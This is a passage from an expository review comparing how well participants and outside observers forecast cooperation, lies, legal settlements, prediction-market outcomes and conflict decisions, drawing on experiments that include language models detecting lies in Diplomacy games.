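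These studies had no spectators, so they can't show that the information came from contact. Two people who reach an understanding may both cooperate and both expect cooperation, and a listener might have predicted the same. But Sparks and colleagues note that predictions seem less accurate when judges only see pictures or video, or when the game comes as a surprise. Smaller groups may also help, since the study that found nothing had the largest groups, and players in Dawes's groups of eight couldn't tell which individuals would defect.

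### Viewers of a television game show

The forecasters in Belot and colleagues' experiment had no contact with the people they judged. They watched clips from a Dutch game show in which two finalists each chose to share or grab a prize, typically worth about €1,700. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The finalists could make short speeches to each other before choosing.

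The 169 viewers, mostly students, could see the players' faces and hear what they said, but never learned the players' choices. They estimated the probability that each player would share, once before and once after the speeches, and earned money under the quadratic rule.

Players shared 43 per cent of the time. On average, viewers put the probability of sharing 7 percentage points higher for players who shared than for players who grabbed. If a forecast above 50 per cent counts as a prediction of sharing, viewers were right 52 per cent of the time, while always predicting grabbing would have been right 57 per cent of the time. The published averages and standard deviations imply that viewers had a Brier loss of about 0.33 after the speeches, well above the 0.25 from forecasting 50 per cent every time. Like the observers of the Green and Red game, the viewers had a little information and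 were far too confident in it.

They also made too little use of the most informative signal:

| What the player said | Players who shared | Viewers' average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered a promise to share | 73% | 55% |
| Promised only when the host asked | 26% | 52% |
| Made no explicit promise | 28% | 50% |

A forecaster who knew only the middle column of this table and what each player had said would have had a loss of about 0.20. This forecaster has the benefit of hindsight, because the viewers got no feedback from which to learn these frequencies. But the calculation shows that a plain transcript contained more information than viewers extracted from the full performance.

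Asking players for a promise seems to have made the promise uninformative. When the host asked whether they would share, all but one said yes, so the answer didn't distinguish those who shared from those who didn't. A participant who presses an opponent for a commitment may learn equally little, so being able to ask may not be much of an advantage over a spectator.

Belot and colleagues argue that viewers could tell true promises from false ones when the host had asked for them. After such promises, the average forecast rose from 43 to 53 per cent for players who kept their word and fell from 56 to 52 per cent for those who lied. The forecasts for the two groups ended up almost equal because viewers had trusted the liars more at the start. Only about five players gave the host a promise and kept it, and viewers' forecasts tended to move back towards the middle regardless. The result is weak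 evidence that people's faces or voices reveal whether they are lying.

The viewers also trusted individuals more than they trusted people in general. When Belot and colleagues asked what percentage of all the show's players had shared, the average answer was 43 per cent, which was exactly right, but the average forecast for the players they watched was 52 per cent. Sparks and colleagues found that participants also overestimated cooperation. Seeing a particular person may be enough to make someone too trusting, even if they don't talk to or depend on that person.

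### Conversation partners as judges of lies

Research on lying offers a more direct comparison, because participants and observers can judge the same conversation. Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker (1991), in *Interpersonal deception*, had interviewers question people who either lied or told the truth. Fifty observers then each watched recordings of two interviews. The interviewers believed more of what they heard than the observers did and were worse at detecting deception.

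Buller and colleagues had expected this, because an interviewer has to keep the conversation going while judging it. Observers who didn't know the study involved deception also relied on more accurate cues than the interviewers did. Interviewers who knew about the deception relied on misleading facial cues, and observers who knew relied on misleading vocal ones.

Observers can do better than conversation partners and still detect lies only slightly better than chance. Vrij (2004) cites a 2000 review of 37 studies in which students who watched video clips of liars and truth-tellers were right 56.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A later review by Vrij, which Belot and colleagues cite, put the average for untrained judges at about 54 per cent. In *Deceptive realities*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues suggest that observers fail too because conversation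 depends on the assumption that people normally mean what they say, which an observer may make as readily as a participant.

Assuming that people are honest causes more errors in the laboratory than it usually does elsewhere. Someone who believes everything will be right half the time when half of all statements are lies, but 95 per cent of the time when 5 per cent are. Interviewers' greater trust might therefore suit ordinary conversation, where most statements are probably true. Their reliance on worse cues is harder to justify, because better cues would help however common lying is.

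A suspicious participant can also change the behavior they are trying to judge. *Interpersonal Deception*, another paper of that title by Burgoon, Buller and colleagues, describes a study that paired friends and strangers for interviews and made some of the interviewers suspicious. People noticed both suspicion and deceit when they were present. A liar who senses an interviewer's suspicion can adjust the story, but a spectator behind a camera doesn't reveal any suspicion to the liar.

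Vrij thought that people might detect lies more easily in friends than in strangers. Results from the few acquainted pairs in the prisoner's dilemma studies are mixed. In Brosig's data they predicted each other perfectly, but in Sparks and colleagues' first study they were right 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 74.5 per cent expected from random guessing in the same proportions.

### Betrayal between long-standing allies

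Contact may help more when it lasts longer than half an hour. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. The game uses no dice, so players depend on allies. Many alliances end in betrayal because only one player can win outright.

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games with about 145,000 messages. They matched alliances that ended in betrayal with alliances of similar length that lasted, and used only messages sent while both sides were still helping each other. Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting alliances and talked less about future plans than their victims did. Shortly before the betrayal, the betrayers became less polite, while their victims became more polite.

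A classifier that used only such features of the language told the two kinds of alliance apart 57 per cent of the time, when chance was 52 per cent. Niculae and colleagues also trained one to recognise when betrayal was close. They scored it by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that get a warning:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

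The classifier scored 0.31. A detector that gave a warning in every season of play would have scored about 0.25, so the language helped only slightly.

Niculae and colleagues say that their classifier predicted betrayals better than the victims did, and that the victims did no better than chance. That comparison is unfair to the players because an alliance entered the sample only if the victim kept helping the betrayer almost to the end. Players who saw a betrayal coming and acted first were left out. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to record players' suspicions during the game.

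### Lies that players labelled themselves

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) studied twelve games of Diplomacy in which senders marked whether each message was a lie and recipients marked whether they thought it was one. Of the 17,289 messages, 842 were lies, or about 5 per cent.

*LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared several judges on 915 messages from one of these games. The models read the conversations and the state of the board. The two GPT-4 scores below are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper.

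| Judge | F1 for detecting lies |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, first attempt | 0.22 |
| Recipients of the messages | 0.25 |
| GPT-4, revising another model's guesses after written feedback from GPT-4 | 0.30 |
| Small neural network trained on labelled lies | 0.32 |

The recipients did far better than random guessing, so they clearly picked up something. But they knew their own plans and had been negotiating with the senders, and a model with neither advantage could match or beat them. Expert players who hadn't been in the game gave less useful feedback than GPT-4 did. Even when GPT-4 revised the guesses using comments from the best of three experts, it scored only about 0.23.

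Recipients did much worse in a later set of games. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between people and Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI. Players suspected 162 of 2,276 messages from other people, but only five of those 162 were lies. They suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages, twice the rate for human messages, although Cicero was less deceptive than the people. Players could reliably tell which opponent was Cicero, so their suspicions may have depended more on who sent a message than on its content.

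### Checking whether an offer is too good to be true

*Should I Trust You?*, by Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses Cicero to detect lies instead of telling them. Part of Cicero estimates how well each player will do after any combination of moves. When one player proposes a deal to another, the detector uses these estimates to calculate three quantities:

- **Bait:** how much the recipient gains by accepting, if the sender keeps the promise.
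- **Switch:** how much worse off a recipient who accepts will be if the sender breaks the promise.
- **Edge:** how much a sender who plans to break the promise gains if the recipient accepts.

Suppose Italy expects a score of 5 from its own plan. Austria proposes a deal that would raise this to 7 if Austria keeps its word and cut it to 3 if Austria doesn't. A treacherous Austria would score 8 if Italy accepted and 5 if Italy refused. The bait is then 2, the switch is 4 and the edge is 3. A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message to decide whether the proposal is a lie.

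Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games, including 80 lies.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model | 0.095 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Small neural network trained on labelled lies | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Detector using Cicero's estimates | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Llama flagged almost half of the messages, and its precision was hardly better than the 0.08 expected from picking messages at random. The detector based on Cicero flagged only 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Its precision was lower, at 0.73, in a much larger collection of games where reviewers compared senders' promises with their actions.

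Of the 61 lies the detector missed, 41 contained no concrete proposal for it to evaluate. It can't use the board to check a false excuse or a show of loyalty. Personal contact might help most with these lies, but recipients' low scores give little reason to think it does.

Both language models in these comparisons are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A more recent test by the blogger philosophybear, in *Lie detection and language models*, used pairs of statements from a different source. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol judged 110 of 159 pairs correctly (69 per cent). A simple statistical model judged 139 correctly (87 per cent) using the internal activations of Ministral-3-8B, which are the numbers this much smaller language model computes as it reads. The blogger warns that the dataset makes lies unusually easy to detect, but the result still suggests that a text can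 contain evidence of lying that even a strong reader misses.

### Which signals need contact

Most of the useful signals in these studies survive in a written record, including volunteered promises, offers that look too good and a partner who stops making plans. The length of a negotiation can also be informative. Belot and colleagues describe a bargaining experiment by Ockenfels and Selten (2000) in which observers guessed correctly 55 per cent of the time whether a bargainer had high or low costs. Ockenfels and Selten thought that objective features such as the length of the talks could explain this accuracy without any involuntary signs from the bargainers.

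A spectator watching a recording can use tone of voice and facial expression, which a transcript omits, but only a participant can choose the questions or try to win a promise. These abilities may explain some of participants' success at predicting cooperation after a conversation, but no study here separates their effect from that of cues a spectator could also have seen.

However, participants have reasons to overlook signs of betrayal. Suppose an ally has a 5 per cent chance of betraying a player this season, and then does something that is twice as likely before a betrayal as at other times. By Bayes's rule, the chance rises only to about 10 per cent, so continuing to trust the ally may be sensible. But after five independent signs of the same strength, the chance is 63 per cent. A player who explains away each sign as it appears, perhaps hoping the alliance will last, never considers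 them together. An observer who reads the whole record at once can do so more easily.

Acting on a suspicion is also risky for a participant. A player who wrongly breaks off an alliance loses the ally's support and may make an enemy of them. An observer can record a 63 per cent chance of betrayal without running these risks.

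## How a stake in the outcome changes a forecast, in bargaining and prediction markets

A player who hopes an ally will stay loyal may also know more about the ally than a spectator. This makes it hard to tell how the hope alone affects the player's forecast. Bargaining experiments avoid the problem by giving people the same evidence but different stakes.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of people negotiate a settlement, one as a motorcyclist seeking $100,000 after a collision and the other as the driver he was suing. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, each person first predicted how much a judge who had read the file had awarded, and earned $1 for coming within $5,000. The pair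 then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment from a pot of $10, which represented the $100,000. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

The award was already fixed, so neither side could influence it, and neither had private evidence about it.

### The gap between plaintiffs and defendants

The same team ran the case several times. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that in a 1993 experiment with 160 students, plaintiffs predicted, on average, an award $14,527 higher than defendants did. The gap was $21,783 in a later experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997).

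Stark and Milyavsky add that the "judge" in the 1993 experiment was a litigation expert who had put a value on the case. The gap is still evidence of bias, because if two groups' average predictions differ by $21,783, at least one of them must be off by $10,891 or more, whatever the true award is.

Optimistic people might also be stubborn bargainers, so a link between wide gaps and failed talks doesn't prove that bias causes the failures. The 1995 experiment tested this by varying when people learned their roles. Half of the pairs learned them before reading the file, and the other half only after reading it and predicting the award. People in the second group were close to being observers when they predicted, since they didn't yet know which result they would want. More pairs in that group reached agreement.

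The evidence for this result weakened when Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Settlement was again less common when participants knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still count the replication as a success because the effect was in the same direction.

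### How a biased forecast prevents a deal

The pairs made sealed offers every five minutes and settled at the midpoint if the offers overlapped. Each failed round cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, up to $25,000. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of P and the defendant expects D. By settling in round k instead of waiting for the judge, each side saves 5,000 × (6 − k) dollars in fees. The plaintiff should therefore accept anything above P minus this saving, and the defendant should pay anything up to D plus the saving. Both can come out ahead by their own predictions only if

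P − D < 10,000 × (6 − k).

In the first round, a pair can agree despite a gap of up to $50,000. The limit falls to $30,000 by the third round and $20,000 by the fourth, so a pair who hold out early for better terms can find that no acceptable deal remains. In the 1997 experiment, the average gap was $6,562 among the 39 pairs who settled and $41,800 among the 10 who didn't.

Babcock and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. Before predicting, half the pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

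| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who settled | 65% | 96% |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In the team's earlier work, just telling people about the bias had not corrected it. Participants expected their opponents to show the bias but thought they themselves were immune.

Part of the improvement may have come from a hint in the instructions. According to Stark and Milyavsky, these students were also told that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', so they could have corrected for the bias without thinking about the case. Stark and Milyavsky cut a sentence they considered too suggestive and gave the revised prompt to half of their 468 law students. The revised prompt still reduced the bias in predictions of the award, but not in judgments of what would be fair.

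### Wishing, projecting and justifying

A stake could distort a forecast in several ways, and the Green and Red game helps to separate them. The column player in that game wants the colours to differ. Suppose this player has chosen Green and must now forecast the row player's move:

| Process | The player leans towards expecting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Green | Green is what the player chose |
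| After-the-fact justification | Red | Red makes Green look like a sensible choice |
| Wishful thinking | Red | Red pays the player 5 points instead of 2 |

Wishful thinking and justifying one's own choice lead to the same forecast here. If somebody else chose the player's move, wishful thinking should still affect the forecast, but the player would have no choice of their own to justify.

Bauer and Wolff tried to tell these processes apart by varying both the game and the question. They asked some players about their own opponent, some about a person who wasn't their opponent, and some about everybody in the session. When players thought about their own opponent, they tended to adjust their forecast to fit the move they had already made, and they didn't project. None of the experiments produced evidence of wishful thinking.

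To avoid these distortions, Bauer and Wolff recommend asking players about their own opponent before they choose a move. With that order, 57 per cent of moves were best replies to the stated belief. When players chose first, the figure was 50 to 72 per cent, depending on the question. The 72 per cent result supports Nyarko and Schotter's warning that players who choose first may justify their move afterwards.

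Neither projection nor justification explains the lawsuit results well. Neither bargainer was in a position like the judge's, and the experimenters assigned the roles, so the bargainers had no choice to justify. Wishful thinking is the obvious remaining explanation, but Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, found that a bias can persist after people no longer have a reason to wish for a particular outcome.

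In an experiment in Bonn, 149 students received the evidence against an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. Each student played an intern for either the prosecution or the defence and spent 20 minutes sketching a pleading. The role then ended, and the students predicted whether a real German court would convict. A correct prediction earned €5, and nothing else they did affected their pay. Those who had worked for the prosecution were still 14 percentage points more likely to predict a conviction than those who had worked for the defence, and their average estimate of the probability of guilt was 16 points higher.

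Engel and Glöckner attribute this to the way people turn evidence into a story. Once people favour one account, they give more weight to facts that support it and less to facts against it, and they don't reverse these adjustments when the incentives change. The lawsuit experiments fit this explanation. Each side remembered more arguments in its own favour, and in Hippel and Hoeppner's replication, the way people weighed the arguments accounted for the whole effect that knowing one's role had on settlement. The process may still start with a preference for one outcome, because in other experiments, assigning people a side made them want it to win.

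This could also explain why Bauer and Wolff found no wishful thinking. Their players had little evidence to reinterpret, while the lawsuit's designers deliberately chose a file that supported both sides.

A former participant may therefore be a poor substitute for an observer who never took part. Engel and Glöckner's students no longer had a stake in the verdict, but they had already read the evidence as partisans. The bias might fade with time, as similar distortions have in other experiments. It also doesn't always reduce accuracy. Three of the four judges Engel and Glöckner consulted would have convicted, so the students on the prosecution's side predicted better in this case.

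### Lawyers and interrogators

Professionals have more experience than students, but they also have more at stake. Kiser, Asher and McShane studied about 2,000 California cases that went to trial after settlement talks failed. Frenkel and Stark (2016) report in *Improving Lawyers' Judgment* that 61.2 per cent of plaintiffs had rejected an offer at least as good as what they got at trial, and 24.3 per cent of defendants had made the corresponding mistake. The average mistake cost plaintiffs $43,100 and defendants $1,140,000. Averaged over all the cases, that is about $26,000 per plaintiff and $277,000 per defendant.

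These figures overstate the bias among lawyers in general. The sample leaves out every case that settled. Rejecting an offer can also be a good decision that turns out badly. A plaintiff with an even chance of winning $100,000 might reasonably refuse $30,000 and then lose. Clients may also want a trial for reasons other than money.

The lawyers' years of experience made no appreciable difference to the error rates, but experience as a mediator was associated with fewer mistakes. In personal injury cases, the error rate was 53.2 per cent for all plaintiffs and 45.2 per cent in cases involving lawyers who also worked as mediators. For defendants, the rates were 26.3 and 16.8 per cent. Mediators regularly consider both sides without a stake in either, and that habit might carry over to their work for clients. But more even-handed lawyers may simply be more likely to become mediators.

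Asking professionals to consider the other side's case may also help them less than it helps students. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of practising lawyers that did not reproduce the benefit in real cases. The researchers suspected that people resist such prompts more when they have invested more in the result.

A participant's bias can also reach observers through a recording of the interaction. In an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, which Autor summarises, people playing detectives questioned suspects about a mock theft. The researchers told some detectives that 80 per cent of suspects were guilty and others that 20 per cent were, and asked them all to try to get a confession. People who later listened to the tapes could tell guilty suspects from innocent ones somewhat, judging 42 per cent of the guilty and 28 per cent of the innocent to be guilty. They also judged 40 per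 cent of suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt, and 30 per cent when the detective had expected innocence. This gap between 40 and 30 per cent could be chance, but it suggests that an observer with no stake can pick up a bias from a participant's questions.

### Players' forecasts of their own rank

In a tournament, players may have a further reason to be optimistic, because they are partly forecasting their own ability. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked people entering two poker tournaments in California and a chess tournament in Portugal what percentage of the field they would beat. The researchers paid for accuracy. In the first poker tournament, a perfect forecast earned $10, an error of three percentage points earned $1, and an error of four or more earned nothing.

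Poker players overestimated their position by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and their forecasts were no better than random guesses. Chess players overestimated theirs by 6 to 7 points, but their forecasts were informative, and stronger players forecast more accurately.

An observer who knew nothing about the poker players could have done better by predicting that each would beat half the field. If finishing positions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that forecast has an average squared error of about 833. Forecasts unrelated to the results have the same error plus their own variance, and a bias of 7 to 10 points adds another 49 to 100.

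The payment rule could explain some of the optimism. It paid nothing for large errors, so it rewarded players for naming the range where they were most likely to finish, and that range can be higher than the average of all the positions they thought possible. Park and Santos-Pinto therefore also let players choose among bets on finishing above various positions. In the second poker tournament, 78.6 per cent of those who replied chose a bet that would pay only if they finished in the top half.

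Luck matters more in poker, but chess players also had a better record to work from. The organisers had posted everyone's Elo rating, a score based on past results, at the entrance to the hall. Even so, the players could have forecast better if they had made full use of what they knew about the competition. An observer with the ratings had most of the same information and no reason to want a particular player to win.

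### How a market turns trades into a probability

A prediction market lets people bet on an event by trading contracts that pay a fixed sum if it happens. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a contract that paid $100 if Hillary Clinton won the 2016 US presidential election. If the last trade was at $60, the price implied a 60 per cent chance that she would win.

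Someone who thought that her chance was 70 per cent would value the contract at $70, and could expect to gain $10 on average by buying it for $60. Such purchases push the price up, and sales by people who think the chance is lower push it down, so the price is supposed to settle where it reflects what all the traders know.

This reading assumes that traders care only about their average winnings. A company that would lose money if Clinton won might pay $65 for the contract as insurance, even if it believed her chance was 60 per cent. As with the hedging players in the Green and Red game, a stake elsewhere makes the stated probability differ from what the forecaster believes.

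A trader's stake also differs from a bargainer's. In the lawsuit experiment, a bargainer could earn several dollars from a good settlement but only one from an accurate prediction. A trader who hasn't bought anything yet can profit only by finding a price that is wrong, and so has a strong reason to be objective. But a trader who then buys contracts on Clinton has a reason to want her to win, and may start to interpret the news in her favor.

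### Why biased traders can produce an accurate price

A market can be accurate even if most of its traders are partisans. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a candidate wins. Sixty supporters think she has an 80 per cent chance, and each wants to buy one contract at any price below $80. Forty opponents think she has a 40 per cent chance, and each wants to sell one at any price above $40. Between those prices there are 20 more buyers than sellers, so the price rises towards $80.

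Now 30 neutral traders who put her chance at 60 per cent join the market. Each will sell one contract if the price is above $60 and buy one if it is below. At $61 there are 70 sellers and 60 buyers, so the price falls. At $59 there are 90 buyers and 40 sellers, so it rises. The price therefore settles at $60, although fewer than a quarter of the traders hold that estimate and the average estimate of all 130 is 63 per cent.

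Forsythe, Nelson and other economists at the University of Iowa ran a small real-money market on the 1988 presidential election. Traders tended to buy shares in the candidate they preferred and to think he had won the televised debates. But a minority of active traders, who made offers close to the current price, showed little of this bias. They did much to set the price, which came very close to the final result.

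Neutral traders can correct partisans only if they have enough money and are willing to trade, which is less certain in a small market inside a company. Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a third firm where employees bet on matters such as sales and project deadlines. Google's market was too optimistic about outcomes that were good for the company. Experienced and successful traders bet against such errors, which generally shrank over time. Even so, the markets at all three firms had a lower average squared error than the companies' own experts, by as much as 25 per cent.

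Employees are closer to being participants than most election bettors are, because their work can affect whether a product ships on time. They may know about a delay before management does, but they may also be reluctant to believe that their project will fail. The company results suggest that a market can use employees' knowledge and offset some of their optimism, provided other traders are free to bet against it.

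### Traders who can decide the event

A few participants can decide the outcome themselves. A chief executive who is about to resign knows more about the resignation than any observer, and a market on it lets them profit from revealing what they know or from changing the outcome.

Suppose a contract that pays $100 if an event occurs sells for $20, and one trader could make the event happen at a personal cost of $5,000. Each contract earns the trader $80 if the event occurs, so causing it becomes profitable with 63 contracts. The trader could also bet against an event and then prevent it. The $20 price may have been a sound forecast of what would happen if nobody had a bet to win, but the market has changed the odds by giving the trader a reason to intervene.

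Manipulation can make such a market look more accurate. If the trader's purchases push the price from $20 to $70 before the event happens, the Brier loss falls from 0.64 to 0.09. Someone who later compares prices with outcomes would think the price had been a good forecast. This is an extreme case of a player making their own forecast come true, and the people on the other side of the trades lose money. If they suspect that an insider is trading, they may stop taking part, and the price will then no longer reflect what they know.

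In October 2025, customers of two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, bet on which words would come up during a quarterly earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. At the end of the call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and read out several of the words. This changed which bets won, and he could have done it without placing a bet himself. US law requires regulated futures exchanges, including Kalshi, to list only contracts that aren't readily susceptible to manipulation, but a contract on what one person will say is hard to protect from it.

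Manipulating the price is harder for a trader who doesn't control the event. A trader who buys contracts only to make a candidate look popular has to overpay, which gives everyone else a reason to sell. Dana and colleagues cite experiments in which such attempts usually failed and could make the price more informative, because they attracted traders who acted on what they believed. That defence doesn't work against somebody who can choose the outcome, because anyone who bets against them loses.

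### Markets compared with asking people

Prediction markets have usually beaten opinion polls and individual experts. This doesn't show that trading is the best way to combine people's knowledge, because a poll typically asks people how they will vote, and an expert's forecast is one person's opinion. Dana and colleagues made a closer comparison, between prices in a market on geopolitical events and a combination of the same traders' stated beliefs. The market required traders to state their own probability, from 0 to 100, each time they placed a trade.

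When the researchers combined the traders' stated beliefs using methods that had worked in earlier studies, the result was at least as accurate as the market price. Combining the beliefs with the price was significantly more accurate than using the price alone, so the beliefs contained information that the price didn't reflect.

A trade can hide much of what a person believes. At a price of $60, someone who thinks the chance is 65 per cent and someone who thinks it is 95 per cent may each buy one contract. The second person might buy more, but how many depends on their money and willingness to take risks as well as their confidence. A stated probability shows the difference immediately. It also lets whoever combines the forecasts correct for known faults, much as the rule fitted to Hyndman and colleagues' spectators predicted better than most of those spectators.

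The people in this study were about to trade on their beliefs, so they may have thought harder than people answering an ordinary survey. The result doesn't show that a casual poll would do as well. But it suggests that much of a market's accuracy comes from having many informed people think about the same question, and that the price is only one way to combine their answers.

Most people who bet on elections or foreign affairs can't noticeably affect the outcome, so a market's success is mainly evidence for pooling the forecasts of observers who have a stake in being right. Where participants do trade, the price mixes their forecasts with everyone else's, so it doesn't show who was more accurate. A company that instead asked its employees to state probabilities could score the people working on a project separately from colleagues who were only watching it, and it wouldn't have to pay anyone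 for making the project late.

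## Acting out a conflict compared with judging it from outside

Observers can also forecast a conflict by acting it out. In a simulated interaction, people with no part in the conflict take the roles of the two sides and negotiate with each other. Their decision is the forecast of what the real parties will decide. They are still observers, because they have no stake in the real conflict and can't change it.

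The New Zealand power company Contact Energy tried this when the government broke up the state's remaining electricity generator in 1999. Contact's executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. Their trading in these roles contradicted what they believed about the market, so they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future" (*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, 2002). One manager's recollection proves little, but Green also tested the method on a set of real conflicts.

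### How a simulated interaction works

Green's procedure has five steps:

1. Somebody writes a short description of a real conflict up to the point of decision, usually changing the names, and lists the decisions the parties might reach.
2. Each student receives one role and adopts it before reading about the conflict.
3. The students form groups with one person in each role, put on name badges and introduce themselves in character.
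4. They hold formal meetings and private talks. They can improvise, provided they stay in character and true to the description.
5. When they finish, they record which decision on the list matches their own. If they run out of time, they record the one they think the group would have reached.

The group's decision is the forecast. In a simulation of a nurses' strike, for example, two students represented management, two the union, and one was a mediator. The two sides had to call in the mediator if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes, because a new law had imposed a similar requirement on the real parties. Of the 22 groups, 18 chose the settlement the real parties had reached.

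Green gave the same descriptions and lists to students who judged alone and to game theorists, who replied by e-mail. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined five of the original conflicts with three new ones. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that named the actual decision.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
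|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
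| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Simulated interaction did best in every conflict, with an average accuracy of 62 per cent from 105 simulations. The game theorists made 101 forecasts and the students judging alone made 354, and neither group did much better than guessing. Green and a colleague also asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers put game theorists first at 50 per cent, followed by simulated interaction at 40 per cent and students judging alone at 30 per cent.

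Experience didn't improve the experts' predictions. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38 per cent of the time, and those with five years or more were right 29 per cent of the time. Green, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, likewise found that experts using unaided judgement were little better than novices.

Forecasters can also run several simulations of the same conflict and predict the most common decision. The most common decision among the role-playing groups was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. This method can work even if most groups are wrong. Only 40 per cent of groups predicted the result of the takeover bid, but no other result was more common. In the Dutch artists' conflict, the most common decision was wrong, though it resembled the real one.

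The share of role-playing groups that reach a decision can also serve as its probability. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, gives an example from a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgement put the chance that the talks would end the contract at 12 per cent, and role-playing put it at 42 per cent. The contract did end. Scored only on whether the contract survived, the Brier loss is 0.77 for unaided judgement and 0.34 for role-playing. Role-playing gave a much clearer warning, but it still favoured the wrong outcome and did worse than a 50/50 forecast, which would have lost 0.25.

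### Imagining the roles and recalling similar cases

Simulations take several people and can take an hour or more, so it would be convenient if one person could imagine the roles instead. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested the common advice to stand in the other side's shoes. They asked forecasters to think about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, and then to predict the decision. Naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right in 31 per cent of 101 forecasts, and second-year university students in 33 per cent of 107. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time, and groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

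Another way to help a lone forecaster is to improve the record of past conflicts they work from. In the structured analogies method, each expert lists as many similar conflicts as possible, rates how similar they are, and matches their outcomes to the possible decisions in the current conflict. Someone else then derives a forecast from the ratings. For the nurses' strike, an expert might list two hospital strikes that ended in compromise and a less similar dock strike that collapsed, which would point to a compromise.

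Green and Armstrong (2007) found in *Structured analogies for forecasting* that experts using structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time across eight conflicts, compared with 32 per cent for experts using unaided judgement. Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60 per cent of the time. That is about as accurate as simulated interaction, which supports the view that a good record and method can matter more than whether the forecaster takes part or observes. But experts may find analogies most easily for common kinds of conflict, which could also be the easiest to predict.

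The forecast also depends on which analogies the experts accept. Green and Armstrong later applied the method to public alarm about global warming. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls the general approach appealing but its execution "disturbingly flawed".

### What acting may add

Someone who judges a conflict alone has to predict one side's first move, the other side's reply, the reply to that, and so on. With a 75 per cent chance of being right at each of four steps, they would predict the whole sequence correctly only 32 per cent of the time. Role-players don't have to predict each offer, because they respond to one that another person has just made. Their responses may still differ from those of the real parties, so role-playing helps only if those responses are more realistic than an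 outsider's predictions.

The lawsuit experiments suggest one reason why acting out a conflict might predict its outcome better than judging it from outside. Real plaintiffs and defendants probably share the bias that distorted the students' forecasts of the judge's award, so that bias could make a simulation more accurate. Two students who both overrate their case may fail to settle, as the real parties would. A neutral observer who sees an obvious compromise may wrongly expect both sides to accept it.

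But interaction between opponents can't be the whole explanation. In one case in Green's first study, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. The students played only the board members, and nobody represented the consumers. Even so, 76 per cent of the groups reached the real board's decision, compared with 34 per cent of people judging alone. Game theorists were right 84 per cent of the time, and this was the only case in which they beat the role-players.

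Unlike a lone forecaster, role-players also concentrate on a single role and decide as a group. The written role descriptions probably don't explain role-players' accuracy, since Green cites an earlier experiment in which the descriptions made no difference to the accuracy of people judging alone. Discussion alone may not be enough either, because experts who collaborated on structured analogies were no more accurate than those who worked alone. To separate the remaining explanations, a researcher could assign each student one role, ask for a private forecast before the groups meet, and compare it with the group's decision.

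### Objections to the evidence

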